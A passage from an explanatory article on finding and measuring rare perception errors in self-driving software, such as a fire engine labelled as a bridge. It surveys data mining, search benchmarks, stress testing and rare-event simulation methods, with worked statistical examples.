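2. Run it on all the data, and extract the features inside each box it draws.
3. Estimate how unusual each object's features are.
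4. Remove objects that are merely difficult, such as distant or half-hidden ones.
5. Send the most unusual of the remaining objects to people for labelling, let software label everything else, and retrain the detector.

For the third step, Jiang and colleagues trained a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple bell curve. If it turns an object's features *x* into a point *z*, then

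log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det(d*z*/d*x*)|

The first term on the right is high when *z* is near the centre of the bell curve. The second term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. The rareness score is −log *p*(*x*), so it is high for objects whose features are uncommon.

Suppose each object has one feature, *x*, and the flow has learned *z* = (*x* − 5)/2. An ordinary car with *x* = 5 maps to *z* = 0, the centre of the curve, and gets a rareness score of 1.6. A fire engine with *x* = 13 maps to *z* = 4 and gets 9.6. The difference of 8 means the estimated probability density is about 3,000 (e⁸) times lower at the fire engine than at the car.

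The fourth step separates rare objects from hard ones. A detector may be unsure about an object because it has seen few like it, in which case more examples should help, or because the object is far away and reflects only a few laser pulses, in which case they will help little. Jiang and colleagues therefore discarded objects that were 50 metres or more away or had 200 or fewer lidar points. A fire engine first seen at 150 metres can still qualify once the car gets closer, and people then label its whole track, including the earlier frames.

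They also tried the filter with a different measure, the variance in scores among five detectors that differed only in their random starting values. If the five give an object scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.13. If they all give it 0.91, the variance is zero, even if all five are wrong.

To compare the methods, the researchers counted how many of the selected vehicles were more than 7 metres long, as most fire engines are.

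| How the software chose vehicles | Share over 7 metres long |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without the difficult objects | 24.6% |
| Unusual features | 30.6% |
| Unusual features, without the difficult objects | 31.9% |

People then labelled 1,268 of the mined tracks, about 3 per cent of the remaining tracks. A detector trained only on the labelled tenth and software-generated labels had an average precision of 43.6 for large vehicles. Adding these labels raised it to 57.1, a relative gain of 31 per cent. A detector trained on human labels for all the data scored 60.2, and mining 6 per cent of the remaining tracks was enough to match that score.

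Simpler ways of choosing tracks did worse. The researchers tried using the hidden labels to pick tracks that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about. The retrained detector scored 34.1 on large vehicles, slightly below the 35.5 it reached with randomly chosen tracks, presumably because most of its mistakes involved hard objects. Picking the largest predicted boxes helped with large vehicles but gave a lower overall score than random choice.

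The large vehicles that the experiment treated as rare made up about 4 per cent of all the vehicles, so they were far more common than a fire engine across a motorway lane. The researchers did not score fire engines separately. Some of the objects that the flow ranked as most unusual were labelling errors, and finding these would help a developer check a validation set.

The method also relies on the detector's own boxes. If the detector draws no box around a fire engine, the method can't extract features from it or score it. The experiment mined only objects labelled as vehicles, so it would also have left out a fire engine that the detector had labelled "bridge".

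More recent systems, like the detector built by Yang and colleagues, use networks trained on much more than driving data. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) describes a method that uses a vision-language model to identify what is in a scene. The method looks for outliers among the objects and also selects scenes for labelling if they contain particular rare objects. In principle, these systems can recognise a fire engine even if the car's detector was trained on very few examples of one.

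### How well can software find a fire engine?

Researchers can measure how many rare objects a search misses only if they know where all of them are. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people look for 90 rare classes in each of 423,798 images from 11 public driving datasets. The work took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, over 7,000 hours of annotators' time.

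The 30 rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public labels. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from a company that sells data-search tools, Mostipak counted only 32 bounding boxes around firefighters.

Embacher and colleagues gave eight search systems a text description of each class, or five example images of it, and had them rank the remaining images (about 79,000) from best to worst match. The researchers scored each ranking by average precision. If every sixth image in a ranking showed a fire engine, average precision would be 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

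| What the systems searched for | Best score, text query | Best score, example images |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engines | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Ambulances and other medical vehicles | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| Firefighters | 41.5% | 27.1% |
| Active emergency lights | Under 3% | 0.3% |
| Average over 90 classes, best single system | 14.3% | 8.3% |

Text queries did better for police vehicles, with a best score of 27.5 per cent. The score for firefighters is unreliable because there are so few images of them that moving one up or down the ranking can change it a great deal. NARADIO, the best system overall, scored only 11.0 per cent for fire engines, while BLIP2, which was worse on average, scored 16.9 per cent.

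The low scores for emergency lights matter because flashing lights at night are known to disrupt detectors. The scores may be low partly because a lit emergency light takes up very little of an image. When Embacher and colleagues divided the objects by size, BLIP2 scored 13.5 per cent for the largest third and 1.4 per cent for the smallest. A whole fire engine also takes up very little of an image at 150 metres. The systems also searched single images, which can't show that a light is flashing.

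Training BLIP2 on the dataset's own labels raised its average score from 9.1 to 12.1 per cent. In a separate test with example images, dividing each image into regions and searching them one at a time raised the average score from 8.0 to 12.5 per cent.

Even a poor ranking saves a great deal of work if one in every six images a reviewer opens shows a fire engine, far more than in a random search. With an index, BLIP2 can search the whole test set in 0.28 seconds. A large vision-language model could check the first few thousand results before a person does. But neither will check the images near the bottom of the ranking, which may show the fire engines that are hardest for any network to recognise.

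### Creating failures instead of finding them

A developer can also take a scene that the software handles correctly and look for a small change that makes it fail. In adaptive stress testing, a search program tries sequences of disturbances and learns which ones lead to failure. It looks for the most likely sequence that causes a failure, because a failure in ordinary rain matters more than one that requires a very unlikely event.

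Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied this to a lidar system. At each step, the search program adds to its score the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. This number is never above zero, and less likely disturbances lower the score more. The score also drops by a large penalty if the scene ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in failure gets the highest score.

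In the first test, the program could delete lidar points from one vehicle, and each point had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing. Each further deletion therefore made a sequence nine times less likely. The program found that deleting 15 points at a single moment turned the vehicle's detected direction by almost 180 degrees, so the software predicted the vehicle would drive the wrong way. An older attack method, which tries to hide the vehicle at every step, deleted 112 points.

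The researchers then added simulated rain to 123 nuScenes scenes recorded in clear weather. They counted a failure when the software lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or badly mispredicted its path.

| Simulated rain | Scenes with a failure, adaptive search | Scenes with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm an hour | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour | 31.7% | 22.1% |

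The 51.2 per cent is the share of scenes in which the program found at least one failure in up to 2,000 attempts, not a failure rate for driving in heavy rain. All the failures in the table were tracking errors rather than wrong labels. Delecki and colleagues did not check them against recordings made in real rain.

A developer could use the same method to search for cases where the software labels a fire engine a "bridge", by varying the vehicle's angle, the smoke around it and the pattern of its lights. The developer would need a realistic simulation of each, and an estimate of how likely each variation is. Both were available for rain because physicists understand how raindrops scatter laser light.

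Image generators can vary the surroundings much more freely. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) started with photographs of a car, a truck or a drone. They kept the object unchanged and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint a new background with fog, snow, glare or autumn leaves. While the generator ran, they repeatedly adjusted it to increase the detector's error.

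Of the generated images, 6.58 per cent made the detector miss the object, mislabel it or report something that wasn't there. (The total number of images is unclear from the paper. The percentage would match 5 of the 76 car images in one comparison, but the researchers also analysed 81 car images that caused failures.) In a common kind of misclassification, the detector labelled a car as a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof. Changing the background alone was enough to change the label, so a fire engine under a motorway bridge might be labelled as a bridge.

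The failures persisted when Zarei and colleagues changed the car's colour or the season, and in short videos made from the images. These variations were also generated, and the researchers report no test on real photographs of similar scenes. Some of the images contained unnatural objects or text. GPT-4o's explanations of the failures were unreliable. When the researchers gave it ordinary photographs of cars that the detector had labelled correctly, it suggested a likely misclassification in all but one of them.

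Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, explain that test images need to be realistic because a failure on an image that no real camera could have produced is probably a false alarm. They therefore altered real photographs by recolouring cars, or by copying cars and pedestrians from one photograph into a suitable place in another, and updated the labels to match. They made 150,000 test images this way for five perception systems.

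Woodlief and colleagues mention Tesla's crashes into emergency vehicles as a reason for their work. They hope eventually to add crashed and overturned vehicles, but could not because the dataset they used has no label for them. A developer whose recordings don't distinguish fire engines from other trucks would have the same trouble adding fire engines.

A developer can check a failure on a generated image by staging the scene on a test track or by using the image to search for similar real recordings. If the detector also fails on the staged scene or the recordings, the failure is real. If the search finds no similar recordings, the scene may be impossible, or the fleet may not have recorded it yet.

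### When the search has the same blind spot

The hardest errors to find are those the detector makes confidently and consistently. If it labels a fire engine "bridge" with a score of 0.91 in all fifty frames, a search for low confidence or changing labels will miss the error. Other detectors trained on similar data may well fail on the same frames, as other classifiers did in the pose experiments.

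A search for unusual features may also miss the fire engine if it uses the detector's own features, as Waymo's did. The detector labeled the fire engine a bridge because some of the features it computed resembled those of a bridge. If the resemblance is strong enough, the fire engine's features lie among those of thousands of ordinary bridges, and the flow gives it a low rareness score. A search that uses a network trained on different images is less likely to miss it.

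The best way to search for these errors is to use evidence that doesn't come from recognising the image. If the camera detector labels a fire engine as a bridge, lidar points at bumper height contradict the label, because the lane under a bridge should be open. The software can detect this contradiction without being able to recognise a fire engine. A bridge label is also suspect where the map shows no bridge, but the map check fails if the fire engine is parked under a real one. Cars without lidar can't use the lidar check, and thick smoke can make it unreliable.

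Later frames in a recording can also reveal mistakes in earlier ones. A detector that mislabels a fire engine from a distance may label it correctly when the car passes it in the next lane, a few metres away. Software that processes the recording afterwards can then apply the later label to the earlier frames. This works only if the car passes safely and the fire engine is easier to recognise up close.

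Records from the emergency services would be even more independent of the driving software. A developer could use alerts like those Cruise received to find every recording made near a fire, whatever the software reported there.

People can then review those recordings. By the rule of three, testing for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 randomly chosen encounters. At a minute each, reviewing them takes 50 hours, which is feasible for a large fleet in a city. The same test is much harder for fire engines across motorway lanes, because the fleet may not have 3,000 recordings of them. Reviewers also make mistakes, and Kang and colleagues found that their automatic checks could catch errors in human labels.

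Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many errors both missed. Suppose a search by features finds 20 mislabelled fire engines, a search by lidar finds 15, and 10 are in both lists. The first search found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the searches are independent, it probably found about two-thirds of all the errors, so there are about 30 in total. Together the searches found 25, which leaves about 5 that neither found. If the two searches tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher.

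### Why a mined collection can't give an error rate

Suppose a fleet records 100,000 encounters with emergency vehicles and the software mislabels 100 of them, or 0.1 per cent. A good search picks out 1,000 encounters, including 60 of the errors. The error rate in that selection is 6 per cent, 60 times the rate in the full set. A search with the same blind spot as the detector might pick 1,000 encounters with no errors at all, and the software would look perfect. Neither selection is a good measure of how the software performs on the road.

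Public collections of corner cases have the same problem. Embacher and colleagues compared their dataset, SearchAD, with CODA, a collection of driving scenes selected for unusual objects. Rare classes were often about ten times less frequent in SearchAD, whose scenes were not selected this way. Preselection can also leave out the hardest examples, because the selection method may not recognise them.

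An analyst can correct for the selection if every encounter had a known chance of being picked. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains the correction, which is to weight each example by the inverse of that chance. But a program that takes only the 1,000 highest-ranked encounters gives the others no chance of selection, and no weighting can recover what was in them. The same is true when engineers save clips because they look interesting.

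Adding random picks helps find errors that the checks miss only if the picks come from all the recordings. Kang and colleagues' selection method reserves a quarter of its labelling budget for random picks, but it takes them from examples that one of its checks has already flagged. These picks help it compare the checks, but they can't uncover errors that no check flagged.

The bias may not matter for training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that it can even help large networks that learn from relatively little data. A developer can therefore mine aggressively for training examples, as long as it keeps a separate random sample for measuring the error rate.

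A mined collection can also make a software update look better than it is. If the 60 errors came from the old version, the old version gets all 60 wrong by definition. A new version might get 40 of them right and still mislabel as many fire engines overall as the old one, because its new errors are in recordings that the search did not select. To compare the versions fairly, the developer has to run both on encounters chosen without regard to how either version performed.

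## Estimating the error rate by simulation

Developers can't estimate an error rate from a mined collection because nobody knows how likely the search was to select each encounter. In a simulator, developers set that likelihood themselves, so they can test dangerous encounters far more often than they occur on the road and correct for this when they calculate the error rate. The estimate is right only if the simulated images cause the same errors as real ones and the developers know how common each condition is on the road.

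### Ten million runs

Suppose the software mislabels a fire engine in 1 encounter in 100,000. The simplest way to estimate this rate is plain random (Monte Carlo) simulation. The simulator samples each kind of encounter as often as it occurs on the road, and the developer counts the errors.

Each run produces a 1 if the software makes an error and a 0 if it doesn't. If the true error rate is *p*, the variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *N* independent runs divides the variance by *N*, so the standard error of the estimate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Dividing by *p* gives the relative standard error:

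relative standard error = √((1 − *p*)/(*N* × *p*))

To estimate an error rate *p* with a relative standard error of 10 per cent, the number of runs *N* must be (1 − *p*)/(0.01 × *p*), or about 100/*p*. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, that is 10 million runs. They would contain about 100 errors, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without an error would be enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to this precision takes over 30 times as many.

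If each run takes a minute, 10 million runs take 19 years on one computer or a week on 1,000, which a large company could afford. But those 1,000 computers would need almost two years to estimate an error rate of 1 in 10 million, and the developer would have updated the software many times by then.

### Sampling the dangerous conditions

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often and giving each error found there less weight. Let *f*(*x*) be the natural probability of conditions *x* and *g*(*x*) the probability with which the simulator draws them. The estimate is

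estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *e*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*)

where *e*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the software makes an error in run *i* and 0 otherwise. If the simulator draws some conditions ten times as often as they occur naturally, each error in them counts as a tenth of an error.

Suppose all the errors occur in thick smoke at night, which is present in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the software mislabels 1 per cent of the fire engines it meets there. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. If the simulator draws only this condition, each error has a weight of 1/1,000. The precision now depends on the error rate of 1 per cent, so the developer needs 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900 runs, about a thousandth as many as it would take to sample all conditions. These runs should contain about 99 errors, which gives an overall rate of 99/9,900 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

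Now suppose that low sun behind the fire engine is equally common and causes just as many errors, but the simulator never includes it. The true rate is then 2 in 100,000, but the estimate is still 1 in 100,000, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. Nothing in the results shows that the estimate is wrong. Running 100 times as many simulations would narrow the interval to between 0.98 and 1.02, but it would still be centred on the wrong rate.

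Reserving some runs for natural encounters makes the estimate right on average over many repeated tests, but nearly every individual test still gives about half the true rate. If the developer reserves a tenth of the 9,900 runs, low sun comes up about once, with a 1 per cent chance of an error. In about 99 tests out of 100, no such error occurs and the estimate stays close to 1 in 100,000. In the remaining test, a single error with a weight of about 10 raises the estimate to roughly 1 in 1,000.

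*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a sampler can underestimate the failure rate while reporting a small error, even when it can in principle draw every condition. The proof covers a quantity that follows a bell curve and causes failures at both extremes. Suppose, for example, that the software fails when brightness is at least 4 standard deviations above or below average. Each extreme has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, so the failure rate is 6.3 in 100,000. A sampler centred 4 standard deviations above average would have to draw a value 8 standard deviations from its centre to find a failure in the dark, which in practice never happens. Its estimate therefore settles at 3.2 in 100,000, and the reported error is small because the program calculates it only from the runs it drew.

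Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of varied conditions, which is why most such tests of driving software cover short scenes with few road users. If the conditions are independent, the weight of a run is the product of the weights for each condition. If each condition multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5, ten conditions multiply it by 58 and fifty multiply it by over 600 million.

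### How a program finds them

A developer seldom knows in advance which conditions cause errors, so a program has to search for them. The cross-entropy method starts by drawing conditions at their natural frequencies. It runs a batch of simulations, picks the most dangerous 1 per cent or so, and changes the sampling to favour conditions like those. After many rounds, it estimates the error rate from the adjusted sampling, weighting each result to correct for the change in frequencies.

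In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with five other vehicles. They tested one driving network that relied on lidar and another that also used camera images. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold of about 0.14 to 0.25 seconds. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

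For the lidar network, the researchers compared the cross-entropy estimates with those from 1.3 million plain runs. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, though, the cross-entropy estimate was 1,080 per million and the plain estimate was 1,330, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

The camera network had no such reference, only an equal number of plain runs (50,000). Its cross-entropy estimates were 33 to 56 per cent lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the cross-entropy estimates better calibrated, and they may be right, since the plain estimate at the lowest threshold is based on about six dangerous runs. But a missed region would also make the cross-entropy estimates too low at every threshold.

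Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. For example, a probability of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of 1 in 10. The program runs a random batch, keeps the most dangerous tenth, copies those runs and makes small random changes to the copies. It rejects any change that makes a run less dangerous than the least dangerous run it kept. It then repeats the process with the new batch. If the runs at each stage were independent, 4,500 per stage, or 22,500 in all, would give a relative standard error of 10 per cent. Copies resemble their originals, so a real search needs more runs.

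*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's camera networks processed simulated images of a motorway in varying weather and traffic. The time to a collision fell below 0.1 seconds in about 1 run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. For such rare events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10. A second sampler, trained on the failures found by splitting, reduced it by a factor of about 100. For events more common than 1 in 1,000, plain sampling was more efficient than splitting.

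The researchers took their reference error rate from 160,000 plain simulation runs. If 1 run in 10,000 fails, that set would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference rate would have a standard error of about 25 per cent of its value.

The failures fell into four groups, in direct sunlight or rain and at high or low relative speeds. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported a high uncertainty in its estimate of where the car ahead was. The planner gave this uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into the car. Norden and colleagues point out that testing perception or planning separately could not have revealed this failure. Most cars that use OpenPilot have radar, but the simulated car did not, so a real car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes.

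Splitting needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. Time to collision works for crashes, and for wrong labels Norden and colleagues suggest a measure based on the perception system's confusion matrix. A developer could also use the gap between the detector's scores for "fire engine" and "bridge". This works if the gap shrinks gradually as conditions get worse. If the label changes abruptly, the gap won't show which runs to keep in the early stages.

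*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed thresholds with a penalty that increases gradually. The method calculates which small changes would make a run more dangerous and makes those changes, while still favouring likely conditions. Between stages, a normalising flow (the kind of network that Waymo used to score rare objects) transforms the conditions so that successive stages overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate. The table gives each method's typical error as a share of the true failure rate, using the same number of simulations for each.

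| System | True failure rate | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Landing rocket, first design | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Landing rocket, second design | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, first network | About 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second network | About 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

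The true rates come from 50 million plain runs for the hill and the rockets, and 2 million for the racing game. Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill, where the failures occupied a thin, irregular region. For the racing game, the table shows only how much repeated estimates varied, so it would not reveal whether they were consistently too low.

The two racing networks steered using the game's images. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but the first failed badly about 2.6 times as often as the second. As with perception scores, a developer could not have found this difference by comparing averages.

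*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* reports the largest speed-ups. Feng, Sun and colleagues train simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments, with a known probability. Learning this is difficult because almost every moment in traffic is uneventful, so they train only on moments in which a crash could soon happen. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

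On a simulated two-lane motorway, their method needed about 91,000 tests to reach a set level of precision. Plain simulation needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The researchers checked the result against 234 million plain runs of 400 metres each, which contained about 37 crashes, or 1.6 per 10 million runs. The new method's weighted results matched the rate, types and severity of these crashes, within the precision of the test.

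In one of the researchers' training variants, the network learned from data it had collected with its own latest sampling strategy. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes had become much more common during training, an apparent sign of success. The researchers avoided this problem by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. Their headline speed-up of 100,000 comes from this comparison. No one could run 20 million tests on a track, so this speed-up has had no direct check like the one in simulation.

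These tests varied the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, so they mainly measure driving decisions. O'Kelly and colleagues ran a camera network on simulated images, but they varied only the traffic. Of the road tests described here, only the OpenPilot test varied conditions that make vehicles harder to see, and it counted near-collisions instead of wrong labels.

### Upper bounds and Deep Importance Sampling

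Since a search can miss a dangerous condition without any warning, a developer may prefer an upper bound on the error rate to an estimate that could be too low. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, describe a method for calculating one, called Deep-PrAE. It assumes that if the software fails in some conditions, it also fails in any conditions that are at least as extreme in every respect. The method then has five steps:

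1. Run simulations, using any search that finds some failures, and record which runs fail.
2. Treat as safe all conditions milder than those of a run that the software passed. If it coped with a smoke level of 3 and a glare level of 2, it should cope with anything up to those levels.
3. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, and adjust its threshold until everything it calls safe is also safe by step 2.
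4. Find the most likely conditions in each part of the remaining region, which may be dangerous.
5. Draw new conditions around all of these points, weight them, and estimate the probability of the whole region.

The region contains every failure and usually some safe conditions, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. A poor network makes this bound higher than necessary, but it's still valid. The final step needs no further simulation, because the network determines which conditions are in the region. The calculation assumes that the conditions follow a bell curve, though Arief and colleagues say it can be extended to some other distributions.

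In a test with two separate failure regions and a known failure rate, the bounds always contained the true rate. A cross-entropy search that used a single bell curve found only one of the regions and gave an estimate of about half the true rate, usually with a stated error below 5 per cent. Splitting gave estimates that were 30 to 40 per cent too low. A cross-entropy search with two bell curves did well, but a developer would have to know that it needed two.

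The researchers also tested a car that follows another according to a simple formula, without perception. Deep-PrAE needed 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, to assess whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. They calculated that plain simulation would have taken 3.7 months. The true crash rate was unknown, so this test is better evidence of the method's speed than of its accuracy.

The central assumption, that more extreme conditions make failure more likely, works for car-following, where harder braking by the car in front generally makes a crash more likely. It works much less well for recognizing vehicles by their appearance, which doesn't reliably get harder as conditions become more extreme. A safe run then doesn't prove that milder conditions are safe, so the bound on the error rate is no longer guaranteed.

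Deep Importance Sampling (Deep IS) is a later method for perception systems by some of the same researchers. *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling* (Arief, Cen and colleagues) argues that an upper bound is of little use for choosing between classifiers with similar error rates. Like Deep-PrAE, Deep IS trains a network to predict where failures occur and samples around the most likely ones, but it then runs the actual classifier on the new samples and counts its errors. This produces an estimate, which can be too low, instead of an upper bound. The initial data must be representative enough for the network to learn the overall shape of the failure region, and the researchers acknowledge that the method's guarantee is much weaker than Deep-PrAE's.

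They tested MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier that correctly classifies 98.7 per cent of the images in a standard German collection. They took one correctly classified image from each class of sign and added random noise to every pixel. The helper network predicted MicronNet's errors with 96.5 per cent accuracy. The program then took 72 hours to find 100 likely failure points and stopped there, although there were far more.

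| Noise | Method | Reported error rate | Images needed for a 10% relative error | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Plain sampling | About 860 in a million | 90,239 | – |
| Stronger | Deep IS | About 860 in a million | 44,204 | 2 |
| Stronger | Deep-PrAE (upper bound) | 8,620 in a million | 21,203 | 4 |
| Weaker | Plain sampling | About 2.0 in a million | 18.2 million | – |
| Weaker | Deep IS | 2.04 in a million | 418,983 | 43 |
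| Weaker | Deep-PrAE (upper bound) | 28.8 in a million | 118,370 | 154 |

With weaker noise, Deep IS came within 2 per cent of the plain estimate, but this agreement is partly luck. At 2 errors per million images, 18.2 million images contain about 36 errors, which gives the plain estimate a standard error of about 17 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent would take about 50 million images by the binomial formula, so the published speed-up may be too low. The image counts also leave out the 72-hour search.

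The bound was 10 to 14 times the true error rate, but it can still be low enough to show that a classifier meets a required limit. A bound of 28.8 errors in a million would show that the classifier met a limit of 100 in a million. It would not show whether the classifier met a limit of 10 in a million, even though the true rate is only a fifth of that limit.

The result is hard to apply to a fire engine. Random noise in separate pixels is more like the noise from a poor camera sensor than like smoke, lens flare or an unusual angle, which change many neighbouring pixels together. The test also uses only one image per class, so it measures how noise affects those images rather than how often the classifier fails on signs in general. To test for the "bridge" label, a developer would have to vary the fire engine's angle, distance, lights and surroundings, and produce a realistic image for each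 combination.

### Who supplies the natural frequencies?

All these methods multiply an error rate in certain conditions by the natural probability of those conditions. If testers assume that thick smoke at night is present in 1 encounter in 1,000 when it is present in 1 in 300, the true overall error rate is more than three times their estimate, and running more simulations will not correct it.

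O'Kelly and colleagues used US government recordings of motorway traffic to learn how other drivers behave, but chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. Sinha and colleagues assume that the natural probabilities are known and warn that a difference between the simulated and real distributions could lead to overconfidence.

If one of these probabilities is 1 in 1,000, estimating it to within 10 per cent takes about 100,000 recorded encounters, by the binomial formula. Cruise's figures suggested one interaction every 18 miles in San Francisco, and at that rate a fleet would collect them in 1.8 million miles. If the fleet met only one fire engine per 100,000 miles, it would need 10 billion miles. Simulation can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed to measure the software's errors, but finding out how often the software meets the conditions that cause them still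 takes just as much driving.

Fire service and weather records could replace some of this driving if the developer accounts for how often conditions occur together. Suppose smoke is visible in 1 road scene in 10,000 but in 1 fire engine encounter in 20. A developer who used the first figure to simulate fire engine encounters would underestimate smoke-related errors by a factor of 500.

A simulator also assigns zero probability to any scene that nobody included. Suppose the missing mass is 1.5 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the software mislabels 1 per cent of fire engines in those scenes. The omitted scenes would add 15 errors per 100,000 encounters, so a simulated estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be far too low.

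### Do simulated images cause the same errors?

Norden and colleagues state that no search method can correct for an unrealistic rendering engine. Unrealistic images can make the estimated error rate too high or too low. If flaws in the simulated images make the detector fail in 1 run in 10,000, the developer will measure about 11 errors per 100,000 runs when the true rate is 1 per 100,000. A simulator with three clean models of fire engines may produce no errors, because the real errors involve an unusual ladder or a dirty reflective panel.

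To check whether a simulator reproduces the detector's real errors, a developer can recreate real scenes in it and run the detector on both versions. The two error rates can match even when the errors occur in different scenes. Suppose the detector mislabels 20 of 200 real fire engines and 20 of their 200 simulated copies, but only 2 fire engines are mislabeled in both versions. Chance alone would produce that overlap, so the simulated errors would not help predict which real scenes are dangerous. If 18 were mislabeled in both, the simulator would be reproducing most of the causes of the real errors.

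Alcorn and colleagues ran checks of this kind in their pose experiments, and the results are good evidence that their computer models were adequate for testing pose. The results don't show that a simulator can reproduce smoke or lens flare, and the errors they checked were common. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, a developer may have no real examples to recreate. The developer can then, at best, check the simulator against more common errors with similar causes.

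A developer can avoid simulated images by using a perception-error model, which estimates from labelled recordings how often the detector misses or mislabels each kind of object in given conditions. The simulator takes the true list of objects, adds errors at those rates and passes the result to the planner. These runs are fast, but they cannot show how often the detector labels a fire engine "bridge", because that rate is one of the model's inputs. If the recordings contain no such error, the model will probably never produce one.

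The model also has to reproduce how long errors last, instead of drawing each frame's error independently. If the detector mislabels a fire engine in 10 per cent of frames, and each wrong frame has a 98 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance that a given stretch of 50 frames is all wrong is about 4 per cent.

Perception-error models are most useful for measuring the harm that an error causes. A tester can force the label "bridge" in 1,000 simulated encounters and count the crashes. If 300 encounters end in a crash, and the detector makes this error in 1 encounter in 100,000, the crash rate is 3 per million encounters. The developer still has to measure the error rate with real or simulated images.

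Generative world models, a newer source of images, are neural networks trained on large amounts of video. They generate new footage and can continue a scene in response to what the car does. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, and the chipmaker Nvidia both announced such models in 2025. These models can add smoke or rain to a scene without anyone programming how smoke scatters light, and their footage can look more natural than a conventional simulator's.

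Simulated footage can look natural to a person and still cause different errors in a detector than real footage would. A world model trained on few examples of fire engines standing across a lane may draw them badly, or turn one into an ordinary truck after a few frames. The detector would then be correct to label it "truck", but the test would count an error unless someone checked the footage. If the developer trains the world model and the detector on the same recordings, the simulation may leave out the same kinds of fire engine that were missing from the detector's training.

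Importance sampling also requires the natural probability of each scene and the probability that the simulator would generate it. When an engineer types "fire engine in thick smoke at night", the world model normally provides neither. The developer can still use the footage to estimate the error rate in that condition, then multiply it by how often the condition occurs in real records. For this estimate to be valid, the footage must show the full range of such scenes. If the world model always shows the fire engine from behind with its lights on, the measured error rate applies only to that view.
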